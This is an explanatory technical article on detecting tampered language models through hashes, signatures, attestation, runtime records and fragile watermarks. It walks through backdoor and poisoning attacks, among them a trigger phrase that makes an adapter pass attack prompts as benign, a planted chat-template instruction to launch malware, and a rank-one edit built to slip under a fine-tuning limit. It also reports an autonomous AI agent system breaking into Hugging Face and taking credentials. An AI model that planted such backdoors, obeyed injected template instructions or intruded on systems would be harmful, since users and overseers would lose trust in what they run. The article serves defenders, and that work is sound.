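# Watermarks and runtime monitoring for detecting tampered language models

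## Kinds of tampering and what a check can compare

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Some developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, while others keep the files and sell access over the internet. Either way, most users depend on a model that someone else trained, stored and perhaps runs, and any of those people may have altered it. Tampering is any unauthorised change to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or the replacement of the model with another, even if it does no harm. Defenders look for tampering by checking stored files, using watermarks that break when the weights change, sending test prompts and monitoring the model as it runs. Each method makes a comparison, and what it compares limits what it can find.

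### What can change in a model

In an article on scanning models for hidden behaviour, Microsoft describes weights as "large tables of numbers" that code turns into answers. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

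A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token. If z(v) is the score of token v, its probability is

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, and that at T = 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. At T = 2 the same weights give 0.75 and 0.25, and at T = 0.5 about 0.99 and 0.01. An untouched model can therefore answer the same question differently from one request to the next, and more or less variably depending on a setting that has nothing to do with its weights.

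Developers also change weights for legitimate reasons. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of the original table of weights W, where B and A are two thin tables whose shared dimension is the adapter's rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-16 adapter adds only 131,072.

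*Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) defines quantisation as mapping high-precision numbers to a lower-precision format, for instance from 32-bit decimals to 8-bit whole numbers, which saves memory. Model merging combines the weights of several models or adapters into one, in the simplest case by averaging them.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it receives a particular input, called the trigger. In a harmless example from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Some owners plant triggers so that they can recognise their own model later. A poisoned model is one that somebody has given harmful behaviour through its training data or fine-tuning, usually hiding it with a backdoor.

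### Five cases

The routes by which a user can end up with the wrong model fall into five cases:

1. Someone alters a model file on a hub (a website for sharing models) or in transit.
2. Someone poisons a model before its publisher signs and releases it.
3. Someone downstream adds a malicious adapter or fine-tune to a sound model.
4. A provider serves an altered or different model behind its interface.
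5. An attacker changes the weights in memory while the model runs.

In a simple example of case 1, *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited one fact in an open model and uploaded the copy under a name one letter away from the real publisher's. Real attackers have tampered with the material packaged around the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the hub Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. One uploader had appended a Windows remote-access program to two model files, after the last block of weights, where loading software never reads. Days later the same uploader rewrote the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model reads it. The new template included an instruction for the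 model to begin its answers with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program.

The attack did not depend on the weights, so it is not tampering in the strict sense, but a check on the whole file would still detect both additions. The attack also exposes a weakness in the choice of reference model, the trusted copy that a defender compares with a suspect one. A user who had recorded the first upload as trusted would have noticed the new template, but would already have had the malware on disk.

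An intruder inside the hub might reach many publishers' files at once. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that July by an autonomous AI agent system, which obtained several of the company's credentials. OpenAI later revealed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

The best evidence for case 2 comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each made of ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish. At every model size, 100 documents were too few, but 250 were enough to make the finished model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, so a larger training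 set dilutes the poison much less than one might expect. The result does not show that backdoors in general would survive a developer's full training process, because producing gibberish is a simple behavior and continued training on clean data slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. But a publisher who failed to notice a backdoor would sign the model in good faith.

In case 3 the original model stays intact. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to sort prompts into attacks and benign requests, adding a few poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. With 25 poisoned examples, the adapter labelled all 60 attack prompts in the test set as benign when the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" preceded them. Without the phrase, its accuracy was 95.7%, the same as that of the adapter trained without poisoned examples. The task was narrow and the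 model small, but the attack also worked on a larger model and on one from another family.

Attackers can spread such a backdoor by merging adapters. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), merging a malicious adapter with a benign one produces an adapter that keeps both the backdoor and the useful skill.

The motive in case 4 is usually money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutions: a smaller model, a heavily quantised version, or a different variant when the advertised one is overloaded. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests for a named model) run by three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers. On a set of medical questions, a Google model that scored 83.82% through Google's own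 service scored about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues chose the three resellers partly for their popularity and do not extend these findings to the other 14 they identified.

Case 5 relies on a hardware fault. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The effect on a weight depends on which bit flips. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the example of a 32-bit weight of 1.5, which becomes −1.5 if the sign bit flips but changes by only about one ten-millionth if the least significant bit flips. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10^38.

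*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on NVIDIA's graphics processors, the chips that run many models, and cut models' accuracy by up to 80%. Damage on that scale is easy to notice. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) presents an attack designed to be harder to notice. It selects up to 50 bits, one at a time, scoring each candidate on how far it pushes the model towards a chosen false answer and how little it disturbs unrelated answers. In the paper's example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answers other questions correctly. The method assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and shares a machine with the victim.

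NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory as the defence. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused errors that this memory could not repair, about one an hour on the card they tested. Such an error normally shuts the processor down. The team used the bit flips to crash machines and gain system privileges, not to edit a model. Editing a model precisely on protected graphics hardware would require combining the two groups' results, which neither group has shown.

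### Change and harm

All five cases raise the questions of whether the model differs from a trusted reference and whether it contains harmful hidden behaviour. Answering one does not answer the other, though people often assume it does.

Quantisation can be a harmless change to a model. It rewrites nearly every stored number, so a hash (a short code computed from all of a file's bytes) no longer matches. But *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) found average accuracy losses of only 0.2% and 0.8% for two 8-bit methods, and *Towards Green AI* (2026) found most 8-bit results within 2.5% of the full-precision score. The 4-bit methods in the first study lost between 1.8% and 6.9% on average, and up to 23% on very long inputs, so whether quantisation is harmless depends partly on the use. It counts as tampering only when it is unauthorised. A publisher may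 release a quantised version openly, but a provider who quietly serves one in place of the advertised model has tampered with it, even if no customer notices worse answers.

Case 2 is the opposite failure. A model poisoned at source matches its hash, because the publisher computed the hash after the poisoning. Any other comparison with the reference will also miss the tampering, since the reference has the same backdoor. In case 3 the base model's hash also matches. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter can change behaviour without modifying the base weights. A hash of the adapter helps only if the user has an independent reason to trust the adapter's author.

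A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers choose their own temperatures, add default instructions and apply penalties that discourage repetition, usually without documenting these settings. The developer of one model in the study applied such a penalty on its own service. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a difference in scores as proof that an endpoint fails to reproduce the official results, but not as proof of the cause.

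Good behaviour on ordinary tests is weak evidence against a backdoor. Microsoft notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, and Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters had matching accuracy scores. To detect the harm, a defender has to find the trigger or some trace that it leaves inside the model.

### Access and watermarks

What a defender can compare depends on their access to the model. White-box access includes the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Black-box access only allows sending queries and reading the answers. A customer in case 4 normally has black-box access, while an operator worried about case 5 has white-box access and could read the weights from memory.

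*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) applies the distinction separately to making a watermark and to checking it, since the two need not match. For example, an owner can use the weights to find inputs whose answers flip after a small edit to the model, and a customer can later send those inputs through an ordinary interface. This matters when the person checking cannot access the model file to compute a hash.

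The word "watermark" covers two tools with opposite requirements. An ownership watermark should survive changes, so that it shows where a model or a text came from. Research on ownership watermarks for neural networks began in 2017, and designers try to make them withstand fine-tuning, compression and pruning (the deletion of less important weights). An intact ownership watermark is therefore poor evidence that nobody has altered the model. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) surveys marks of this family, many of which sit in the generated text and trace it to its source. A fragile watermark, an idea from 2019, should break when the weights change, so that its loss signals tampering.

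Some researchers have tried a compromise, a semi-fragile watermark that tolerates pruning but breaks when someone inserts a backdoor. In effect, they use a method for detecting change to judge whether a change is harmful. Gao and colleagues observe that the watermark's settings are hard to choose because the line between benign and malicious edits depends on the situation.

### Alarms and error rates

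A model's answers vary by chance, so a check that relies on them has to be statistical, usually a hypothesis test. The tester assumes that the answers come from the reference model (the null hypothesis), works out how much some measurement would vary if that were true, and sets a threshold for raising an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of untampered cases that the test flags, and the detection rate, or power, is the share of tampered cases that it flags.

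The reference model answers "no" to the earlier yes-or-no prompt one time in ten, and a tampered copy might do so four times in ten. The tester asks 20 times and raises an alarm at five or more "no" answers. The false-alarm rate is then 4.3% and the detection rate 94.9%. Raising the threshold to six cuts false alarms to 1.1%, but detection drops to 87.4%. If a subtler edit made the model answer "no" 15% of the time, the tester would detect it in only 17% of tests at the original threshold.

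Suppose an honest provider runs the untouched reference model at T = 2. The model answers "no" a quarter of the time, and the five-answer rule flags it in 59% of tests. To bring this provider's false alarm rate back under 5%, the tester has to raise the threshold to nine "no" answers, which lowers the detection rate for the tampered copy, still at T = 1, to 40%.

*API-TAIL* handles this problem with a composite null hypothesis, which counts an endpoint as honest if any of a range of legitimate settings could have produced its answers. With 200 requests per audit, the method flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider secretly swapped the model on a tenth of requests, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the detection rate was zero even with 400 requests.

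Measured detection and false-alarm rates hold only for the conditions of the experiment. If tampering is rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works, can also lower the detection rate, for example by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

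## Hashes, signatures and attestation

Static verification compares a model's stored files with the publisher's record, without running the model. The files either match the record or differ from it, so the check avoids the statistical errors of a behavioural test. The user still has to decide whose record to trust and make sure that the model they later query is loaded from the files they checked.

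### From a folder of files to a signature

The comparison relies on a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit code. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody has found a practical way to build two files with the same code.

A hash is only as good as the place it came from, so publishers add a digital signature. The publisher computes it with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot produce a new one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. In practice it works like this:

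1. The publisher hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the whole manifest and stores the signature in a separate file.
4. The publisher announces the public key, or the identity that the signature should carry.
5. The user downloads the model, recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.
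6. The user repeats the check before loading the model.

Signing the whole manifest authenticates the files as a set. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could pair new weights with an old configuration file and every signature would still verify.

When the check passes, the files are byte for byte the ones that the key holder signed, but somebody may have poisoned the model before its release. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing a match as confirming that the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". A malicious publisher can also sign files. The uploader who hid a remote-access program in two model files on Hugging Face could have signed both, and the signatures would have verified. Nesbitt (2026) similarly argues in *Signing is for the bad days* that a matching hash is evidence that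 the bytes have not changed since somebody recorded them, but not that they were correct when recorded.

### Keys, identities and provenance

Private keys can leak, and a thief can use a long-lived key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing system that the OpenSSF tool supports, replaces long-lived keys with certificates that last about ten minutes. The signer logs in through an email account or an automated build system, receives a certificate that ties a fresh key to that identity, signs the model and throws the key away. The user checks that the certificate names the expected identity, such as a company email address. Sigstore also keeps a public log of signatures, which publishers can search for any that somebody else made in their name.

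This arrangement depends on the verification software being sound. On 3 December 2026 the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely. The flaw, which Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains, involved a signature scheme called Ed25519. A signature in this scheme consists of a point R on a curve and a number S, and the verifier accepts it if

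S·B = R + h·A,

where B is a fixed point, A is the public key and h is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore accepted a public key equal to the curve's zero point. The term h·A then vanishes whatever the message is, so a single signature with S·B = R is valid for every file in the world. A timestamp from the certificate's ten-minute life stayed valid as well, because the signature it covered never changed. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on 22 November, the day Chainguard reported it. The fixes covered the Python library, on which, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the model-signing tool runs.

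A provenance record adds information about how a file was made. For ordinary software, it can name the source code, the version and the automated process that built the release. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026), Nesbitt describes the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process and carried valid provenance records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no provenance records. The records helped investigators separate the two batches, but a user who required valid provenance would still have installed the first.

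Provenance for models is less developed. In September 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper on tamper-proof records for machine learning. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues want to add details such as training data sources and hardware to the OpenSSF format. A signature would stop other people from altering those details, but the details would still be the publisher's own account of the training.

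### Who signs models

Model signing is new. Version 1.0 of the OpenSSF tool came out on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025), and the formal signature format followed in June. The package page for version 1.1.1 still lists the tool as alpha software (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025).

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, and was the first major hub to offer this. In the example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the user checks a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 against NVIDIA's certificate. A match shows that NVIDIA published the files, but the user still relies on NVIDIA to have checked that they are the weights Meta released. The user also downloads the certificate from NGC, so an intruder who controlled the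 whole service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A cautious user would therefore keep a certificate obtained earlier.

IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore under a named IBM email address, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried signing models automatically at upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the signing format, but describes the work as a prototype and an experiment, so the listing is weak evidence of routine use.

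In the Kaggle design, the hub confirms the uploader's identity. This makes signing almost effortless, but someone who steals an uploader's account can sign as that uploader, and someone who controls the hub's login system can probably sign as anyone. The public log would at least preserve evidence of the false signatures.

Hugging Face, the largest of these hubs, has long let users sign individual changes to a repository. In the most recent count, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. That count predates the OpenSSF format. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the verification status shown on Hugging Face's website because the company did not publish its users' public keys, which outsiders need to check the signatures themselves. In a forum thread, *Location of Public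 GPG Keys*, the company said it had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for doing so.

Hugging Face's command-line tool can also compare a downloaded model with the checksums on the hub. This detects a corrupted download or a later change on the user's disk, but it would not detect a file that an intruder had replaced at the source along with its checksum.

### PoisonGPT

The PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023 shows how much verification depends on the choice of reference. Huynh and Hardouin altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to give a false answer about who first landed on the moon, and uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI". According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the planted falsehood.

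The altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%, so ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed the edit. Comparing the weights' hash with one from EleutherAI's own page would have exposed it immediately, but a hash from the fake page would have matched.

Signatures would have had the same weakness. If Huynh and Hardouin had signed the model under their look-alike name, a tool that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted it. The OpenSSF tool's Sigstore mode requires the user to enter the expected identity, so the check would have failed for a user who entered EleutherAI's. But a user who had not noticed the missing "h" in the page's name might well have copied the wrong identity.

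### When the change is authorised

Hashes are all or nothing. Merging an adapter into the weights or correcting a typo in a configuration file breaks the match just as quantisation does, and the user sees the same failure that a malicious edit would cause. (An adapter in a file of its own needs its own signature.)

Publishers deal with this by signing each version separately. NVIDIA instructs users to work out which version of a model their software will load, then fetch the signature for that version. Separate signatures do not help when a third party fine-tunes the model, because the original publisher's signature no longer applies and any new one only identifies the third party.

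Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose a check that tolerates limited changes. The base model's publisher and the fine-tuner each release a commitment, a short code that fixes a set of weights without revealing them. The fine-tuner then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Here the statement is that the difference between the two sets of weights, Δ, stays within a limit that the verifier chose. The limit can apply to

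- the overall size of Δ, measured by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes);
- the rank of Δ, which suits LoRA;
- the number of weights that changed.

The rank proof gives an idea of how this can work without anyone reading the weights. A table has rank r or less if it is a sum of r simple tables, each the product of one column and one row. Shang and colleagues treat the entries of Δ as the coefficients of a polynomial in two variables, and the rank condition becomes

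P(X, Y) = f₁(X)g₁(Y) + … + fᵣ(X)gᵣ(Y).

The fine-tuner commits to all the polynomials first. The verifier then picks a random point (x, y) and checks that both sides agree there. Two different polynomials agree at very few points, so for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a false claim has less than a 1 in 2²⁴⁰ chance of passing.

Shang and colleagues tested the system on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after fine-tuning it with a rank-8 adapter. The proof took 6.2 minutes to generate and 10.5 milliseconds to verify. It was 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the full list of changes. When they tightened the limit to rank 4, the check rejected every adapted layer. In separate tests it caught all 500 rank-16 updates that were falsely declared as rank 8, and all 500 updates that changed 500 weights but were declared as changing 100. The timings are provisional because the prototype simulates part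 of the cryptography. The system also cannot yet handle quantisation, which changes almost every weight in no simple pattern, and the paper leaves mixed-precision updates to future work.

The size limit looks weaker than the paper reports. To show that an update respects it, the fine-tuner adds up the weight changes 40 times, each time after multiplying them by a new random pattern of +1s and −1s. The fine-tuner then proves that every sum is correct and within a threshold, without revealing the changes to the verifier. With the paper's settings, its formula puts the threshold at 4.4 times the permitted size. An update 1.5 times the permitted size, spread evenly over the weights, would produce a sum above that threshold only about 0.3% of the time, so 40 sums would catch it in about 13% of attempts. The paper reports catching 498 out of 500, so the experiment must have used a stricter threshold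 or some other rule. The soundness proof has a related gap, because it treats an upper bound on the chance of a large sum as a lower bound. Under the published formula, an update would have to be nearly two and a half times the permitted size before the check rejected it 95% of the time.

### Could a permitted change hold a backdoor?

Even a perfect proof would not rule out hidden behaviour. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their method limits how the weights change but does not guarantee that the resulting model is benign. Their adversarial tests all used updates that exceeded the declared limit, so the tests do not measure what an attacker could do within it.

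Other attacks suggest that a change within such limits can do quite a lot of harm. According to *Poisoned AI Models*, PoisonGPT's makers used an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing), and a rank-one edit is well within a rank-8 limit. Lelle's poisoned adapter would pass any rank limit that a clean adapter with the same settings passes, because the trainer sets the maximum rank before training and poisoned examples do not change it. The bit-flip attack by Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan changes at most 50 weights, which is within a limit of 100.

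A size limit has the same problem, because a small change can be concentrated where it matters. Take one of GPT-2's feedforward tables, with 768 × 3,072 weights, and the limit of 3.0 that Shang and colleagues set for it. Spread evenly, the allowance moves each weight by only about 0.002. An attacker could instead use

Δ = 3uvᵀ,

where u and v are lists of numbers with length 1. This has size 3 and rank 1. When activations x enter the layer, the change shifts its output by 3(v·x) in the direction u. If v·x is close to zero for ordinary text but reaches 10 when the trigger appears, the output shifts by 30 with the trigger and hardly at all without it. Finding such a clean direction in a real model may be difficult, and the later layers would still have to turn the shift into harmful text. But the limit itself does nothing to prevent it.

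The proof is still useful for checking whether a supplier did roughly what it promised. It would expose a supplier who replaced the model, or retrained all of it while claiming to have added a small adapter. Anyone worried about a backdoor would also need to scan for triggers or examine the model's behaviour.

### From the checked file to the running model

A hash check applies to a file at one moment. OpenSSF recommends checking signatures each time a model is used, including when somebody uploads it, deploys it or builds another model from it. Even then, an attacker may change the weights after the software has loaded them, or redirect the software to another file. (Some researchers put the check inside the weights themselves, with watermarks that break when they change.)

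An operator can watch for this with the tools that security teams already use on other servers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list the records worth keeping:

| What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Uploads and label changes in the internal model store | A poisoned model under a label such as "latest", which servers load at their next restart |
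| Writes to model files by privileged accounts | Someone replacing weights on the server's disk |
| Changes to settings that tell the server which model or code library to load | A server redirected to a malicious file |
| Attempts to attach a debugger to the model's process | Someone editing the model in memory |
| Size and pattern of changes in each model update | An unusually large or concentrated edit |

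The position paper also recommends checking the signature and hash immediately before loading. It gives arguments for keeping these records but no measured detection rates. The records add little overhead and would catch many ordinary intrusions, but an attacker with full control of the server may be able to disable or edit them. A Rowhammer attack, which flips bits through the hardware, need not write to a file or attach a debugger. To detect it, the operator would have to hash the weights in memory again or notice a change in the model's behaviour.

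All these records belong to the operator, so they give little assurance to a customer who distrusts the operator. Hardware attestation is meant for that customer. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software inside it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip maker. A remote user can check the signature and compare the hash with that of software they have inspected.

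*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to extend this to a secret model. The server program is open source, and the hardware attests that this exact program is running. The program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. Users can trust the hash because they can read the code that computed it. An auditor can also test the weights in a similar environment and certify, for example, how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in its input. The certificate then applies to any server that attests to the same hash.

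Attestation seems to slow models only modestly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* measured a model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced 943 tokens a second with attestation and 971 without it, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was larger, about 15%, from 117 tokens a second to 99. The slowdown may be different for much larger models spread over many processors.

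The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) saves time by hashing the weights once at startup and reusing the result for every answer. The isolated environment should stop other software from changing the weights afterwards, but if a hardware fault flipped a bit in them, the system would still report the original hash.

A September 2026 standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, uses attestation in the other direction, to protect a model's owner from its customer. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes how a provider releases confidential weights to a customer's machine only after the machine proves that it runs an approved serving program. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from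 real chips.

### What a remote user can verify

Someone who uses a model over the internet has no file to hash. The provider can send a signed receipt naming the model behind each answer, but *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that the receipt comes from the party whose cheating the user wants to detect. The receipt might be useful as evidence in a dispute.

With attestation, the user can verify which server program is running and which weights it loaded. For an open model, they can compare the attested hash with the one the original developer published. The developer of a closed model may not publish a hash, but the user can still check that today's weights are the same as last month's, or the same as the ones an auditor tested. Attestation does not rule out a backdoor that was there from the start.

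The user also has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to physical attacks. *FlashProve-Next* adds that this kind of attestation ties the service to particular graphics processors and does not extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. Attestation is available only if the provider offers it.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider would prove that a committed model produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next*, building a proof with the most efficient full system so far takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long per processor as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt. Such systems also prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The provider's real server rounds its numbers differently and will sometimes choose another token, and then even an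 honest provider cannot produce a valid proof.

Schemes that need less computation are less general. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports adding only 0.97% to the provider's running time for LLaMA2, an open model from 2023, without requiring the user to rerun the model. The user would still need to know which commitment belongs to the genuine model. Customers whose provider offers neither attestation nor proofs can only test the model's answers, and those tests are subject to the uncertainty about sampling and settings that static verification was supposed to avoid.

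## Watermarks designed to break when weights change

A fragile watermark puts the evidence of tampering in the model itself rather than in a publisher's record. In one design, the owner writes authentication data into the weights, and the verifier needs white-box access to read it. The other design uses inputs whose answers change when the weights change slightly, and usually doesn't require modifying the weights. Many papers call these inputs triggers or fragile samples, but "sensitive inputs" avoids confusion with backdoor triggers.

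### A check inside four weights

Suppose a model stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 255, which takes eight bits. The last two bits matter least, since changing them moves the weight by at most 3. The owner can keep the top six bits and overwrite the last two with a check.

Take a block of four weights: 90, 141, 203 and 38. Their top six bits, read as numbers, are 22, 35, 50 and 9. The owner's secret key is the list 17, 102, 58, 211 and 73, and the check is

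(17×22 + 102×35 + 58×50 + 211×9 + 73) mod 251 = 31,

where "mod 251" means the remainder after dividing by 251. In binary, 31 is 00011111. The owner splits this into 00, 01, 11 and 11 and writes one pair into the last two bits of each weight. The block becomes 88, 141, 203 and 39.

Now someone flips the top bit of the third weight, which turns 203 into 75. The verifier recomputes the check from the top six bits and gets 183, but the stored bits still hold 31. With this formula, changing the top bits of any single weight always changes the check. An attacker who changes several weights without knowing the key has about a 1 in 251 chance of escaping detection.

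The mismatch also narrows the damage to these four weights, because every other block still passes. To find the exact weight, the owner could arrange the weights in four-by-four grids and store a check for each column as well as each row, which takes two more bits per weight. If only the second row and the third column fail, the altered weight is where they cross.

An attacker who holds the key can avoid detection. After changing the third weight, they compute 183 and write its bits into the block. The block's weights are then 90, 143, 73 and 39, which pass the check. The verifier needs the same key, so anyone who can check the mark can also forge it, which is not true of a digital signature.

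Even without the key, a determined attacker could defeat the toy scheme. Five marked blocks give five equations, which are normally enough to solve for the five secret numbers, so a real scheme needs a proper cryptographic function. The attacker could also swap two whole blocks, because each would still contain a valid check. To prevent this, the check must depend on the block's position.

### Marks in image classifiers

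Researchers developed fragile watermarks mainly on image classifiers. The survey by Gao and colleagues traces the white-box design to Guan and colleagues, who in 2020 hid a SHA-256 hash in the parts of a network that least affected its answers. A year later, NeuNAC could locate damage to within a block of weights, but it missed some changes. By 2022, Zhao and colleagues had developed a watermark that could also restore part of a damaged model's performance.

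Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, explain what a fragile watermark needs by describing two simple designs that an attacker can defeat. In the first, the owner sets the last bit of every weight to 1. Almost any edit will disturb this pattern, but an attacker can restore it by setting those bits back to 1. In the second, half of each weight's bits are a copy of the other half, so an attacker can avoid detection by editing both halves alike. The check should therefore depend on a key and tie different weights together.

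The scheme shuffles a layer's weights into a secret order. It preserves the leading 11 of each weight's 32 bits and uses the last 20 for checks, some of which also include the leading bits of the previous weight. If one weight is damaged, its neighbour's check bits help to restore it. The paper reports that the scheme detected every modification and recovered the weights well when an attacker had altered fewer than 20% of them.

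The example formulas in the paper are too weak for real use. One part of the check combines the leading bits of two neighbours with exclusive-or, so flipping both bits leaves the result unchanged. The other part is a remainder modulo 512, which depends only on the last nine of the bits it is meant to cover. Reversing the sign of every weight in a layer would leave both parts valid. The paper notes, however, that a designer could use a different hash function or a more complex calculation.

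Overwriting 20 bits also cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, from 73.93% to 58.27%, probably because small errors grow as they pass through the layers. Gao and colleagues raised it to 74.01% by adjusting the one remaining bit in each weight. However, their procedure kept an adjustment only if it improved accuracy on the test images, so 74.01% is probably a slight overestimate.

### Inputs on a decision boundary

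The other design began with He and colleagues in 2019. For a small change Δ in the weights W, a model's output on input x is approximately

f(W + Δ, x) ≈ f(W, x) + (∂f/∂W)·Δ.

He et al. searched for inputs that made the derivative ∂f/∂W large, so that a small change in the weights would produce a large change in the output. In 2021, Aramoon et al. also required the input to be close to a decision boundary, where the classifier assigns almost equal probability to two or more labels and a slight change can alter its prediction.

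Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, move ordinary training images towards such a boundary in small steps. For a classifier with n labels and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they measure how uneven the prediction is:

D = Σ pᵢ(pᵢ − 1/n)².

D is zero when all the labels are equally likely. The method then repeats the update

x ← x − ε·sign(∇ₓD),

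which nudges every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that lowers D. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would raise D, but its stated aim is to minimise it.) After up to 10,000 rounds, the owner records the image and the label that the model gives it. To check a copy of the model later, the owner submits the images again. A single changed label counts as tampering.

Yin and colleagues call the method black-box because it uses only the model's output probabilities. But the formula needs a gradient, and computing one normally requires the weights or many queries.

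To measure sensitivity, they added random noise to all the weights and counted how many of the images changed label:

| Image set | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.0005 | Noise of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 83% | 75% | 70% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 94% | 76% | 22% |

The noise figures are standard deviations. On a fourth set, CIFAR-100, the smallest noise was 0.001, and 56% of the images changed label at that level. The paper's claim to detect changes of about 0.0001 is therefore well supported for the two sets with ten labels, but less so for larger ones. The method still clearly improved on the same group's *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation* (2022), whose inputs changed label at most 5% of the time at that noise level.

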